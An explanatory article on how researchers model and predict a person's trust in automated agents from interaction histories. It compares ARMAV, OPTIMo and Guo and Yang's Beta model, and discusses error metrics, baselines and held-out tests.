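# Predicting a person's trust in an agent from their interaction history

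## What trust is, and how a prediction of it is tested

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined trust in autopilots, factory controllers, drones, cars, decision aids and, more recently, AI assistants. Trusting a system more or less than its abilities warrant can do damage. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that gave the field a widely used definition of trust, describes the pilots of an Airbus A320 who failed to take over while the autopilot crashed the plane. It also describes the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators trusted automatic controllers too little, rejecting them and losing much of their benefit.

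A system with a running estimate of its user's trust could adapt to it, for instance by trying to repair trust after a sudden drop. The system could ask the user how much they trust it, but Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, point out that people under heavy workload or time pressure may be unable to stop and answer. Researchers therefore try to predict trust from interaction history, the record that the person and the agent leave as they work.

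Here is an invented record of that kind, with a setting modeled on an experiment that Yang, Schemanske and Searle described in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). A person sees two pictures and picks the one they remember from an earlier session. An automated aid then recommends one of the two, the person makes a final choice, and the screen shows whether that choice was correct. In this record, the person rates their trust in the aid only twice.

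| Trial | Aid's recommendation | Person's response | Trust rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | accepted | |
| 2 | right | accepted | |
| 3 | right | rejected | |
| 4 | right | accepted | |
| 5 | right | accepted | 70 |
| 6 | wrong | accepted | |
| 7 | right | accepted | |
| 8 | wrong | rejected | |
| 9 | right | accepted | |
| 10 | right | accepted | 64 |

The person's trust fell by six points between the two ratings, but their acceptance rate stayed at four out of five recommendations in both the first half and the second.

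That gap is the difference between trust and reliance. Trust, in Lee and See's definition, is a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals in an uncertain situation where they could be harmed. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting, rejecting or overriding the agent's output, or delegating to the agent. Lee and See place trust in a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. The person may have rejected the output at trial 3 only because they remembered that picture well.

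So reliance is imperfect evidence of trust. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) conclude in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* that the two generally rise and fall together, but that the strength of the link varies widely.

The table also contains two histories, and a model can predict trust from either. The second column is the performance history, which lists the agent's successes and failures as the person saw them. The third is the behavioural history, which lists what the person did. A fuller log would also include response times and interventions.

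A forward prediction estimates trust from one of its causes, the agent's performance. Yang and colleagues measured how much trust ratings changed after each trial. Averaged over the situations they distinguished, a correct recommendation raised trust by about 1.6 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 4.3. Between trials 5 and 10 the aid was right three times and wrong twice, so starting from a rating of 70, the forward prediction is 70 + 4.8 − 8.6, or about 66, compared with the 64 the person reported.

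A model that starts from behaviour works backward, estimating trust from one of its effects. Using acceptance rates alone, it would detect no change here. To do better, it needs to account for what else makes people accept or reject, such as how hard the trial was or how sure they felt. Other models work in both directions, forecasting trust from the agent's performance and then correcting the forecast when the person's behaviour does not fit it. In all of these designs trust is a hidden state, meaning that no one observes it directly and the model estimates it from its causes or its effects.

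### From one questionnaire to a time series

For a long time, most studies measured trust only once, with a questionnaire at the end of the experiment. Yang and colleagues call this the snapshot view. Researchers used it to identify more than two dozen factors that influence trust, from culture and age to the reliability of the system. But a snapshot can't distinguish a person whose trust is rising through 60 from one whose trust is falling through 60, and the two may behave quite differently an hour later. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, criticise questionnaires for the same reason and compare them with behavioural measures and physiological ones, such as skin conductance, which researchers can record continuously.

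The alternative is to collect a short rating after every trial. Yang and colleagues did so with 75 people over 40 trials each. Each person used an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Final trust averaged 56.6, 73.8 and 81.6 respectively, much the same pattern a snapshot study would find. But reliability had no significant effect on how much trust changed after each trial. People with the 70% aid ended with lower trust because they met more errors rather than because they reacted more strongly to each one.

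Repeated ratings have their own faults, which matter because most models treat the rating as the truth to be predicted. A single slider may miss parts of trust that a longer questionnaire would capture. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, also suspect that repeatedly asking people whether they trust an agent makes them wonder whether they should, and judge it more critically.

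### Lee and Moray's model

John Lee and Neville Moray published the first well-known time-series model of trust in 1992, after an experiment with a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Pump faults began at trials 26 and 40. One lasted a single trial, and the other lasted for a full day of trials, according to Dekarske and colleagues. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and dropped sharply at the faults.

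Lee and Moray first tried ordinary regression, predicting each rating from the plant's performance and the presence of a fault on that same trial. Such a model has no memory. On the first trial after a fault it treats the person as if the fault had never happened. They therefore moved to an autoregressive moving average vector model, or ARMAV, "autoregressive" meaning that past values of a quantity help to predict its next value. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues give it as:

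T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust on trial t. P is performance, which Lee and Moray measured as the plant's output divided by its input, and F marks a fault. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults. The three φ terms set how much carries over from the previous trial, and a(t) is random noise. Trust on a given trial is therefore a share of the previous trial's trust, plus the effects of current and recent performance and faults, plus noise.

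Suppose, as an invented example, that φ₁ is 0.8, A₂ is −2 and φ₃ is −0.3, and that a fault lasts one trial. Trust drops at once by 2 points. On the next trial, 80% of that loss would remain, or 1.6 points, but the φ₃ term adds back 0.6, so trust is 1 point below where it would have been without the fault. The deficit then shrinks by a fifth each trial, to 0.8 and then 0.64. The experiment had produced this pattern. Lee (1992) reports in his dissertation on the same plant, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, that the effects of both brief and continuous faults spread over several trials.

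The dissertation also reports a time-series model that accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the three automatic controllers in a second experiment. The model's inputs included reported trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias. The percentages therefore measure how well the model predicted reliance, though they are easy to misread as measuring how well it predicted trust.

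ARMAV has limits that shaped later work. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that it offers no explanation for why the influences should add up, and that it needs measures of performance and faults that suit that plant and may not exist elsewhere. The instructions may also have made the model look better than it is. Lee and Moray told participants that they would be assessing the plant's performance, with trust as one of four criteria, and Dekarske and colleagues think this wording may have led people to tie their trust to performance more closely than they otherwise would. The equation also takes the previous trust rating as an input. When no one is supplying ratings, the model must use its own earlier predictions instead, and its errors can accumulate.

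### Three regularities

Later modellers mostly build on three findings listed by Yang and colleagues. Trust at one moment depends heavily on trust the moment before (continuity), failures usually change it more than successes do (negativity bias), and an average person's trust settles over repeated interactions with the same system (stabilization).

ARMAV has the first of these built in, and a large enough fault weight will give it the second, but the third is harder to achieve. In Yang and colleagues' averages, trust rises by 1.6 points after a correct recommendation and falls by 4.3 after a wrong one. An aid that is right 90% of the time gives 36 correct recommendations and 4 wrong ones in 40 trials, so trust should climb by about 40 points. A person who began at 70 would then finish at 110 on a scale that ends at 100. Real participants with that aid finished at 81.6 on average, so the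 steps must get smaller at some point. In ARMAV, though, a given fault lowers trust by the same amount at trial 50 as at trial 5, and Guo and Yang note that its predictions can leave the rating scale, so the modeller has to cut them off at the boundary. Their own model, which represents trust as a Beta distribution, keeps predictions on the scale and gives each new success or failure less weight as experience accumulates.

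The evidence for negativity bias is good, at least in the picture task. Yang and colleagues compared trials that differed only in whether the aid was right, and trust reliably fell more when the aid was wrong than it rose when the aid was right. This was true even for people who saw a dozen failures in 40 trials. Earlier studies had included only one or two failures, so trust might have dropped sharply in them because failures were rare.

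But the aid's successes and failures do not fully explain the changes in trust. When people began with the right answer and the aid recommended the wrong one, trust fell by 5.0 points if they ended up wrong and by 3.7 if they ended up right. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when it led a person to correct a wrong answer and by 1.2 when it confirmed a right one. A model given only the aid's record of right and wrong recommendations cannot distinguish the two cases in either pair, so some of its error will come from lacking the person's initial and final answers.

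All three regularities also describe averages. Guo and Yang examined 39 people who supervised simulated drones and found four who reported very low trust almost throughout, whatever the drones did. Other people's trust rose and fell without settling. Hoff and Bashir's scheme, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues adopt, helps sort out such differences. Dispositional trust is the trust a person has before meeting the agent, based on their personality, beliefs and background. Learned trust comes from experience with this particular agent. Situational trust depends on the conditions of the moment, including the person's workload and mood. An interaction history bears most directly on learned trust. It reflects dispositional trust only indirectly, as a starting level, and may leave out much of the situation.

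### Scoring a prediction

When the target is a rating, researchers usually report the typical distance between predicted and reported trust. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors. Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more. Errors of 2, 2, 2 and 10 points give an MAE of 4 and an RMSE of 5.3. Both measures depend on the rating scale. When Guo and Yang applied a version of ARMAV to their drone data, its RMSE was 0.101 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

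If the target is a choice, such as accept or reject, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of choices the model predicted correctly. Log-likelihood adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to what happened. It is stricter than accuracy because a confident mistake lowers it sharply. For example, the person in the opening table accepted eight of ten recommendations. A model that gives acceptance a probability of 0.8 every time and one that gives it 0.99 both always predict "accept", so both are 80% accurate. The first has the better log-likelihood, about −5.0 compared with −9.3, because values closer to zero are better.

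Neither of these models has learned anything about trust, even though 80% looks like a good score. Every score should therefore be compared with a baseline, which is a prediction that requires no insight. For choices, the usual baseline is the majority class, which predicts whatever the person does most often. For ratings, it can be a constant, such as the average of all ratings, or the last-rating baseline, which assumes that trust still equals whatever the person last reported. The last rating is a strong baseline because of continuity. In the opening table, its error is 6 points, compared with about 2 for the forward calculation. The gap would probably have been much smaller if the person had given a rating after every trial.

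A prediction error means little unless the reader knows how recent the user's last trust rating was. Guo and Yang varied how often a new user reported trust and kept the rest of their model the same. The average RMSE was 0.059 with a rating on every second trial, and it rose to 0.064 with one every five trials, 0.072 with one every ten and 0.085 with one every twenty-five.

### New data, new people, new tasks

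A test's difficulty also depends on what data the model has already used. In the easiest test, the modeller fits the model to a person's first sessions and predicts that person's later ones. This suits a personalised model, which has parameters fitted wholly or partly to the individual. A held-out person test is harder because the model must predict people who contributed nothing to its training, as is ordinarily the case with a new user. The held-out task test is the hardest. A person may trust one function of a system and not another, which Lee and See call functional specificity. For example, a driver may trust a car to keep its lane but not to merge. A record of lane keeping is therefore little help in predicting trust in merging unless the model has some way to relate the two.

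Some evaluations don't fit neatly into one of these classes. Guo and Yang left out one participant at a time and learned the general pattern from the other 38, so this was a held-out person test. But to predict the left-out person's later trust, the model also used that person's first ten ratings and, in the main comparison, one more every ten trials.

The study by Dekarske and colleagues shows how much the result can depend on the test. Eighty people searched a grid for odd-looking circles alongside software agents that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the circles they had found. The agent's capability changed from trial to trial for one group and stayed the same for 21 trials in a row for the other. ARIMAX, a modern relative of ARMAV, predicted the next trust rating from the agent's capability and from earlier ratings and errors. Its RMSE was 0.067 in the first group and 0.048 in the second,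 compared with 0.097 and 0.062 for a regression that used capability alone.

Those gains come from testing each model on the group that supplied its coefficients. When the researchers swapped the models, most of the advantage disappeared. The model from the second group scored 0.094 on the first, barely better than the regression's 0.097, and the model from the first group scored 0.067 on the second, slightly worse than the regression's 0.062. This comparison slightly favors the regression, which kept coefficients from the group it was predicting. Still, although the people and the order of agents were new, the task was the same.

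The regression explained only about 18% and 20% of the variance in individual ratings, and its standard errors imply a typical error of roughly 0.3 for a single person. Errors below 0.1 must therefore refer to each group's average rating, which is much easier to predict than one person's trust because individual variation largely cancels out.

Pooling people's data can also make a model look better than it is, because people differ in their average trust. Suppose three people each use the same aid for four trials, and the aid fails on the third.

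| Person | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Model's prediction, every trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 90 | 75 | 80 | 82.5 |
| B | 55 | 60 | 45 | 50 | 52.5 |
| C | 25 | 30 | 15 | 20 | 22.5 |

The model always predicts each person's own average trust. Its RMSE is 5.6 points, less than a quarter of the 25.1 points from predicting 52.5 for everyone, and it explains 95% of the variance in the ratings. But when the aid failed, all three people's trust fell by 15 points. The model missed all three drops because it captures how trusting each person is on average, but nothing about what changes their trust.

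A similar pattern appeared in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Scores on a questionnaire about people's general tendency to trust machines helped predict their trust after the last trial, but had no significant effect on how much they adjusted their trust from one trial to the next. A model using such a questionnaire could score well across many people and still fail to detect that one user has just lost confidence.

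Subtracting each person's average from their ratings and predictions before comparing them fixes this by scoring the changes separately. The flat model in the table explains none of the variance on that measure. Dekarske and colleagues partly did this by rescaling each person's ratings to run from 0 at their lowest to 1 at their highest, which removes much of the difference in level. Their method is reasonable for analysing a finished experiment, but an agent could not use it in the middle of a session because it would not yet have the person's highest and lowest ratings.

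## Drone supervisors: one trust model for each person (OPTIMo)

OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, estimates a person's trust every few seconds during a session. Anqi Xu developed it at McGill University with his supervisor, Gregory Dudek, for robots that steer themselves while a person watches and occasionally takes over. Like ARMAV, it forecasts trust from the robot's performance, but it then corrects the forecast using the person's actions. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) gives the fullest account of the model and the experiments that led to it.

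### Why one model for everyone fell short

Xu began with a single model for all users. Thirty people from McGill's computer science school watched software steer a simulated drone along farm roads, in sessions of under a minute, and rated their trust before and after each one. Xu made the software fail at different moments. Trust fell when the software lost the road for no apparent reason, but tended to rise slightly when it failed at a junction. Xu had told participants beforehand that the software couldn't choose between roads, and he thinks they deliberately didn't blame it for that. The effect of a failure on trust could therefore depend on what people thought had caused it.

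He then fitted a regression that predicted each change in trust from the software's failure rate, its distance from the correct path, how often the person intervened, and how they judged the software afterwards. He tested it on a fifth of the participants, whom he had left out of training. The RMSE was 0.19 on a scale of trust change from −1 to 1, and Xu expected 95% of errors on new users to fall within ±0.37. A predicted gain of 0.2 could therefore mean anything from a loss of 0.17 to a gain of 0.57.

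Xu attributes this to differences between people. In a separate analysis that included questionnaire answers, things like driving experience and attitudes to self-driving cars predicted changes in trust better than anything that happened in the session. A robot would rarely have those answers, so he decided to learn each person's habits from their own interaction record.

Xu notes that a larger training set would probably also improve the regression's accuracy on new people. Its RMSE was only 0.13 on the people it was trained on. The regression learned from about 24 people, so the experiment can't show how well a single model would do with several hundred.

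### The drone study

For OPTIMo, Xu recruited 21 robotics researchers, mostly graduate students, at a Canadian robotics network's field trials in 2014. They supervised a simulated drone as it followed the edge of a highway, a forest path, a coastline, and the shores and hillsides of a fjord. The study had ten sessions of about a minute each, and the last five repeated the first five.

The steering software looked for a boundary in the camera image and steered the drone along it. The user could take over by pushing a stick on a gamepad and hand control back by releasing it. Every five to ten seconds, the gamepad vibrated to prompt the user to press a button indicating whether their trust had increased, decreased or stayed the same. After each session, the user rated their trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

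The ratings were strongly related to who the person was (F = 17.4) and how much they had intervened in the session (F = 76.2). F compares the variation a factor accounts for with the variation left over. The robot's logged failures had a much weaker relationship with the ratings, which was not significant at the usual threshold (F = 3.02, p = 0.08).

The software logged a failure only when it found no boundary at all. If a drone followed the wrong line of trees with high confidence, the first sign of trouble in the log would have been the supervisor taking control. Interventions may have predicted trust so well partly because they reflected failures that the software didn't detect, so the results don't show that people hardly cared about failures.

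In the repeated sessions, people intervened about as often the second time they flew over a stretch of terrain, and their button presses added up to about the same total. Xu found no significant difference in either, but people's trust ratings had changed. A model based only on how often people took over would have been unlikely to detect that change.

### One update, step by step

OPTIMo is a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that uses probability rules to describe how quantities influence one another over a series of time steps. Each step is a short window, three seconds long in the version meant for live use. Trust in each window depends on trust in the previous window and on the robot's performance. The user's takeovers, button presses and ratings depend on trust. OPTIMo assigns a probability to each of 300 possible trust values between 0 and 1. This distribution can have two peaks when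 the evidence conflicts, for instance if the robot keeps failing and an inattentive user keeps pressing "trust gained".

Each update starts with a forecast from performance:

expected T(k) = T(k−1) + b + w·P(k) + d·[P(k) − P(k−1)]

T(k) is trust in window k. P(k) is performance in that window, from 0 for failure to 1 if the software worked throughout. The other three terms, b, w and d, vary from person to person. Xu prints one participant's model in full, with b at −0.0089, w at 0.0153 and d at 0.0029. Three seconds of good performance therefore raise this person's trust by 0.0064. The first three seconds of a failure lower it by 0.0118, and each further window of failure lowers it by 0.0089. At the rate for good performance, trust would take a little over three minutes of faultless flying to climb from 0.5 to 0.9. The forecast has a spread of 0.005 around its center because people don't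 always react the same way.

OPTIMo then checks each possible trust value against what the person did. For the same participant, the probability of a takeover is:

S(131.2 − 157.1·T(k) − 9887·[T(k) − T(k−1)] + 83.84·E(k))

S is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It maps 0 to 0.5, large positive numbers to nearly 1, and large negative numbers to nearly 0. E(k) is 1 if there was an outside cause for the takeover, such as an instruction to follow a different boundary, and 0 otherwise. The constant 131.2 reflects this person's general readiness to take control.

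The weight of 9887 is large because the changes in trust it multiplies are small. A drop of 0.004 within one window adds about 40 to the sum, as much as if trust had been lower by a quarter of the whole scale. For this person, then, a takeover is mainly evidence that trust has just fallen, and much weaker evidence that trust is low.

Suppose that trust was 0.900, that this value is certain (which keeps the arithmetic short), and that the robot's log shows no failures. The forecast is 0.906. Working the two formulas through gives these averages:

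| What the user does in the next three seconds | Estimated trust |
|---|---|
| Leaves the robot in control | 0.907 |
| Takes over, with no outside cause | 0.897 |
| Takes over because the route has changed | 0.903 |

At a trust level of 0.9, this user is likely to take over only if trust has fallen by at least 0.001, which had a forecast probability of about 7%. If the user does take over, OPTIMo discards nearly all the other possibilities, and the trust estimate falls even though the log shows no problem. If the route has changed, a takeover is also compatible with steady or slightly rising trust, so the estimate still rises. The model already treats leaving the robot alone as likely, so observing it adds little information.

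Button presses work similarly. A press of "trust gained" favors values above the previous window's trust. The formula makes a small allowance for pressing the wrong button, which participants in the drone study admitted to doing when the gamepad vibrated. A rating moves the estimate only part of the way toward the reported value, because OPTIMo assumes that a rating typically misses the person's actual trust by about 0.1. If the estimate had a spread of 0.05, a rating 0.1 below the estimate's center would lower it by roughly 0.02.

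All of this is filtering, which means estimating current trust from events so far. Smoothing revises each estimate after the session ends, using later events as well. If a user ends a session with a very low rating, smoothing also lowers the estimates for the preceding windows, since trust rarely collapses in three seconds. A robot in the middle of a flight can only filter. Xu used smoothing to train the models, alternating between estimating how trust moved through the training sessions and adjusting the person's ten parameters to fit that path. Five ratings alone can't determine ten parameters, so the fitting also uses the takeovers and button presses from a hundred or more windows.

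### Other reasons to take over

The outside-cause term works well in the drone study because the experimenter scripted the route, so the software had the exact time of each change in instructions. A robot at work usually won't have a signal that its supervisor has changed their mind. Even in the study, the term didn't cover every cause. Participants earned points for keeping the drone on its boundary, but only a tenth as many while they were steering, and they lost points if it strayed too far. Some decisions to take over or hand back control may therefore have been motivated by the score.

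A supervisor's attention also matters, because someone busy with another task may leave a failing robot alone even if they don't trust it. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), people supervised an object-collecting robot while also doing a target-tracking task. Unlike OPTIMo, the paper's model tracks changes in the supervisor's engagement as well as their trust.

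How quickly a person steps in can also indicate their trust. Liu, Hiraoka and Tanaka (2019), in *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system*, put 13 people in a driving simulator with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. At the end of the last drive, a trailer swerved to reveal a stopped vehicle that the system could barely detect. Among the nine drivers who braked and had usable data, those who reported more trust during the event braked later (r = 0.75). OPTIMo only records whether a takeover happened within a window, so it would miss timing differences shorter than three seconds.

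The correlation may partly reflect inattention, though. Drivers reported trust using paddles on the steering wheel. Holding one meant moderate trust, holding both meant complete distrust, and touching neither meant complete trust. A driver who was not paying attention would therefore have scored as highly trusting and would also have braked late.

Liu and colleagues found a reason to expect different habits from different people. Most drivers tended to move their feet away from the pedals only when they reported complete trust. Two cautious drivers kept a foot on the pedals when they trusted the system and sometimes took it off when they didn't. With two people this is only a hint, but a model that learned from the majority how foot position relates to trust would have wrongly predicted both drivers' trust.

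People can also behave differently while reporting similar trust. In the driving experiment reported in *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), drivers reported similar trust whether the assistance system gave them much or little awareness of the situation, but the behavioural measures of trust differed clearly between the conditions. If OPTIMo treated such a difference as a change in trust, its estimate would not match what the drivers reported.

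### How accurate the estimates were

Xu trained each person's model on their first five sessions and predicted their ratings in the last five. He compared these models with his earlier regression, called ARMAV, and with a running total of button presses that other researchers had used to track trust. He fitted some of the comparison models to each person and others to everyone's data together. RMSE is on the 0-to-1 rating scale, and the last column counts the people whose ratings correlated with the predictions at a statistically significant level.

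| Model | Fitted to | RMSE | People with a significant correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPTIMo, one estimate per session | each person | 0.12 | 7 of 21 |
| OPTIMo, one estimate every 3 seconds | each person | 0.16 | 7 of 21 |
| ARMAV, from logged failures | each person | 0.32 | 2 of 21 |
| ARMAV, with an outside measure of performance | each person | 0.27 | 2 of 21 |
| ARMAV, with an outside measure of performance | everyone | 0.14 | – |
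| Earlier regression, without the true flight path | each person | 0.76 | 2 of 21 |
| Earlier regression | everyone | 0.19 | – |
| Running total of button presses | no fitting | – | 8 of 21 |

OPTIMo had the lowest error, and it beat the other personalised models by a wide margin. Personalisation alone can't explain this, because it made ARMAV and the regression much worse. Their fits depend on the ratings, and each person supplied only five for training. OPTIMo could be fitted separately to each person because it learns from every takeover and button press. The ARMAV fitted to everyone had nearly as low an error, but it used a measure of how often the boundary was out of the camera's view, which wouldn't be available to a robot in the field.

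The correlations are weaker evidence for OPTIMo. Xu's threshold was loose enough that about two people in 21 would pass it by luck, so ARMAV's two passes are no better than chance. Having only five ratings per person also makes it hard for a good model to pass. Still, adding up the button presses did as well as OPTIMo. A running total can't place anyone on the rating scale, but it can track when a person's ratings rise and fall.

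OPTIMo's predictions didn't use the later ratings, but they did use the button presses, with which users reported changes in their own trust. So the errors of 0.12 and 0.16 don't measure how well trust can be predicted from takeovers and performance alone. Guo and Yang later ran a version of OPTIMo without takeovers on other data, and its RMSE was 0.139, against 0.072 for their own model.

This was the easiest kind of test, and training and testing even used the same stretches of terrain. Xu does not report a last-rating baseline either, so it is hard to tell how much OPTIMo learned beyond each person's usual level of trust.

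### A robot that slows down when trust falls

Xu then used the trust estimate to control the robot. Whenever a user's estimated trust dropped well below its recent peak, the drone slowed down and steered more smoothly until it recovered. The slower flight gave the user more time to step in, and Xu hoped users would also see it as hesitation. He set the threshold for slowing down separately for each person, based on their earlier behaviour.

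Forty-six people, again from McGill's computer science school, each spent about 20 minutes training their own model. They then worked with three versions of the drone, one that slowed to 80% of its speed when trust fell, one that slowed to 60%, and one that did not respond to trust. OPTIMo's RMSE on the ratings in this second part was 0.14. It correctly predicted whether there was a takeover in 73% of the windows, and it predicted 58% of the button presses correctly. Xu compares his button-press results with the one in three expected from guessing, but he had told users to press "unchanged" by default, so always predicting "unchanged" may have easily beaten one in three.

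The mildly cautious drone ranked best on users' trust and their sense of its effort to collaborate, taken together (p = 0.003). It also ranked best on terrain covered and takeovers needed, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.061). None of the four measures differed significantly on its own. The very cautious drone was the least trusted of the three, and participants complained that it was slow.

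The experiment did not include a drone that slowed down for a simpler reason, such as after every takeover or at random. Users may have liked the smoother flying and the extra time to react, regardless of what triggered the change. So the result supports occasional caution, but it doesn't show whether the drone needed a trust model to decide when to be cautious.

Twelve of the participants later rode in a self-driving research car on a one-kilometre gravel circuit, holding the gamepad. Xu reused the models trained on their drone flights, so this tested the models on a new task but with the same people. The RMSE rose to 0.21, and its spread from person to person rose from 0.07 in the drone experiment to 0.18, so the models seem to have transferred well for some passengers and badly for others. These figures are rough because each passenger gave at most three ratings. Xu suspects that the physical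 danger and the value of the car, over a million dollars, made people more cautious than they were with a simulated drone. If so, the parameters describe how a person reacts to one robot in one situation, and a riskier situation needs new ones. Passengers again tended to prefer the cautious version, but with 12 people the difference was not significant.

### What each new user has to provide

The model needs twenty minutes of flying, prompts every few seconds and a rating after each session before it is useful to a person, which is a lot to ask. Its parameters then stay fixed. Everything in the drone experiments happened within about an hour, so they don't show whether a person's model still fits after a month with the same robot. Nearly all the participants had technical backgrounds. The 21 in the first OPTIMo study had programmed robots for four years on average, and probably understood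 better than most people why robots fail.

Xu suggests grouping people with similar parameters, so that a new user could start from the model of people like them. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) grouped 51 people who supervised a simulated swarm of search robots into three clusters, which they labelled ambivalent, pessimistic and optimistic. They fitted one model to each person, one to each cluster and one to the whole population. They trained the models on people's first full session and tested them on the second.

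The population model had the largest worst-case error, which supports Xu's case for personal models. But the models for the pessimistic and optimistic clusters had smaller worst-case errors than the personal models. Williams and colleagues think some people reacted differently in the second session, and their personal models had been fitted too closely to quirks of the first session.

That explanation is plausible and would also apply to OPTIMo, but the comparison is uneven. The optimistic cluster held about 8% of the participants, or roughly four people, and the worst error among four people will usually be smaller than the worst among 51. In the pessimistic cluster, the fitted weights imply that better performance lowers trust, which is hard to believe of a third of the participants. The clusters also don't yet save a new user any effort, because Williams and colleagues could assign people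 to a cluster only after fitting a personal model to each of them.

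## Threat-detecting drones: trust predicted from the agent's successes and failures

The model that Guo and Yang published in 2020 needs much less data than OPTIMo, which requires takeovers, button presses and twenty minutes of training flights before it can track a new user's trust. Guo and Yang's model uses the agent's success or failure on each task and an occasional trust rating. It describes each person with four numbers and initially estimates them from the values that fitted earlier users, so it can make personal predictions after only a few ratings.

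### Counting successes and failures

The model keeps two running totals for each person. Alpha (α) stands for good experience with the agent and beta (β) for bad experience. Both start above zero, because people arrive with some opinion of drones or robots already. If the agent succeeds at a task, α grows by an amount w_s. If it fails, β grows by w_f. Predicted trust is the good share of the total:

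predicted trust = α / (α + β)

Guo and Yang illustrate the rule with a w_s of 20 and a w_f of 50. The table applies those weights to three people.

| α | β | Trust now | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 70 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 600 | 400 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The first person's trust rises 7 points after a success and falls 20 after a failure. Most of the difference comes from the larger weight on failures. But even if both weights were 20, a failure would move this person's trust more than a success would (10 points instead of 7), because trust above 0.5 can fall further than it can rise. For the second person, a success moves trust slightly more than a failure does. With these weights and a total of 100, that happens whenever trust is below one third. So the model has the negativity bias that earlier experiments found,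 but not for people who already distrust the agent.

The third person's trust is also 0.60, but it rests on ten times as much experience, so a single result barely changes it. This is how the model makes trust settle. After many tasks the starting totals no longer matter, and trust approaches a level that depends only on the two weights and the agent's reliability, r:

long-run trust = r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

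For an agent that is right 80% of the time, this gives 16 / (16 + 10), or about 0.62. With equal weights, trust would settle at 0.80, the agent's reliability. It settles lower because each failure counts two and a half times as much as a success.

The formula fits the results of Yang and colleagues' picture-task experiment fairly well. With w_f set to 1.7 times w_s, a ratio chosen here to suit those results, the formula gives long-run trust of 0.58, 0.70 and 0.84 for aids that are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. Participants' final ratings averaged 0.57, 0.74 and 0.82.

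Another drawback of the rule is that it counts successes and failures but ignores their order. Suppose the first person in the table sees 80 successes and 20 failures, which brings their predicted trust to 0.61, and then the drone breaks and fails ten times in a row. Predicted trust falls only to 0.52, whereas a real user would probably lose confidence much faster. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes the agent's ability stays constant. That would not be true of the search agents that Dekarske and colleagues used, whose capability could change from one trial to the next, or of any product that receives software updates.

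### Learning a new person's four numbers

The four numbers are the two weights and the starting values of α and β. To estimate them, the model treats each trust rating as a random draw from a Beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 whose center and width depend on α and β. With α at 60 and β at 40, the center is 0.60, and about two thirds of ratings should fall within 0.05 of it. A set of four numbers fits a person well if it makes their actual ratings likely.

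Guo and Yang first found the best-fitting numbers for each earlier user, who had rated their trust after every task. The spread of those numbers across users forms the prior, which describes which values are common. Most users started with a higher α than β, meaning a favorable view of the drones, and most had a larger w_f than w_s.

For a new user, the model fits its four numbers to the ratings so far, giving more weight to values that were more common among earlier users. This prior has the most influence when there are few ratings. The model refits the numbers after each new rating. Between ratings they stay fixed, and predicted trust changes only when the agent succeeds or fails.

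Guo and Yang had few participants, so they treated the four numbers as independent when building the prior, although the numbers are probably related. Multiplying all four by ten leaves every trust prediction unchanged and only narrows the expected scatter of the ratings. All four should therefore be high for a person whose ratings stay close to the predicted curve and low for a person whose ratings are erratic. A prior that ignores this link assigns probability to combinations that few real people have, such as large starting totals with tiny weights, which would mean that trust barely changes. Guo and Yang say a larger dataset would allow them to drop the assumption.

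### The test on 39 people

The data came from an earlier experiment. Participants had to steer four simulated drones with a joystick and find threats in the drones' camera images, but they could see the display for only one task at a time. The drones reported "danger" when they detected a threat, and were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each person completed 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust after every one.

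The prior for each left-out person came from the other 38 people. The model also used the left-out person's first ten ratings and one more every ten trials. The table shows the RMSE on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the 39 people.

| Model | Average RMSE | Standard deviation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Beta model | 0.072 | 0.053 |
| ARMAV | 0.101 | 0.052 |
| OPTIMo, without behavioural inputs | 0.139 | 0.080 |

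The Beta model was significantly more accurate than either of the other two models. Guo and Yang think this is partly because its adjustments to predicted trust get smaller as the person gains experience with the agent. That is plausible, since most participants' trust changed a lot in the early trials and then settled.

But Guo and Yang gave all three models only the drones' performance history, to compare them on equal terms, so OPTIMo could not use takeovers to correct its forecasts. The result is good evidence that the Beta rule forecasts trust from performance better than the other two rules do. The comparison didn't test whether an agent learns more from its own record or from its user's behaviour.

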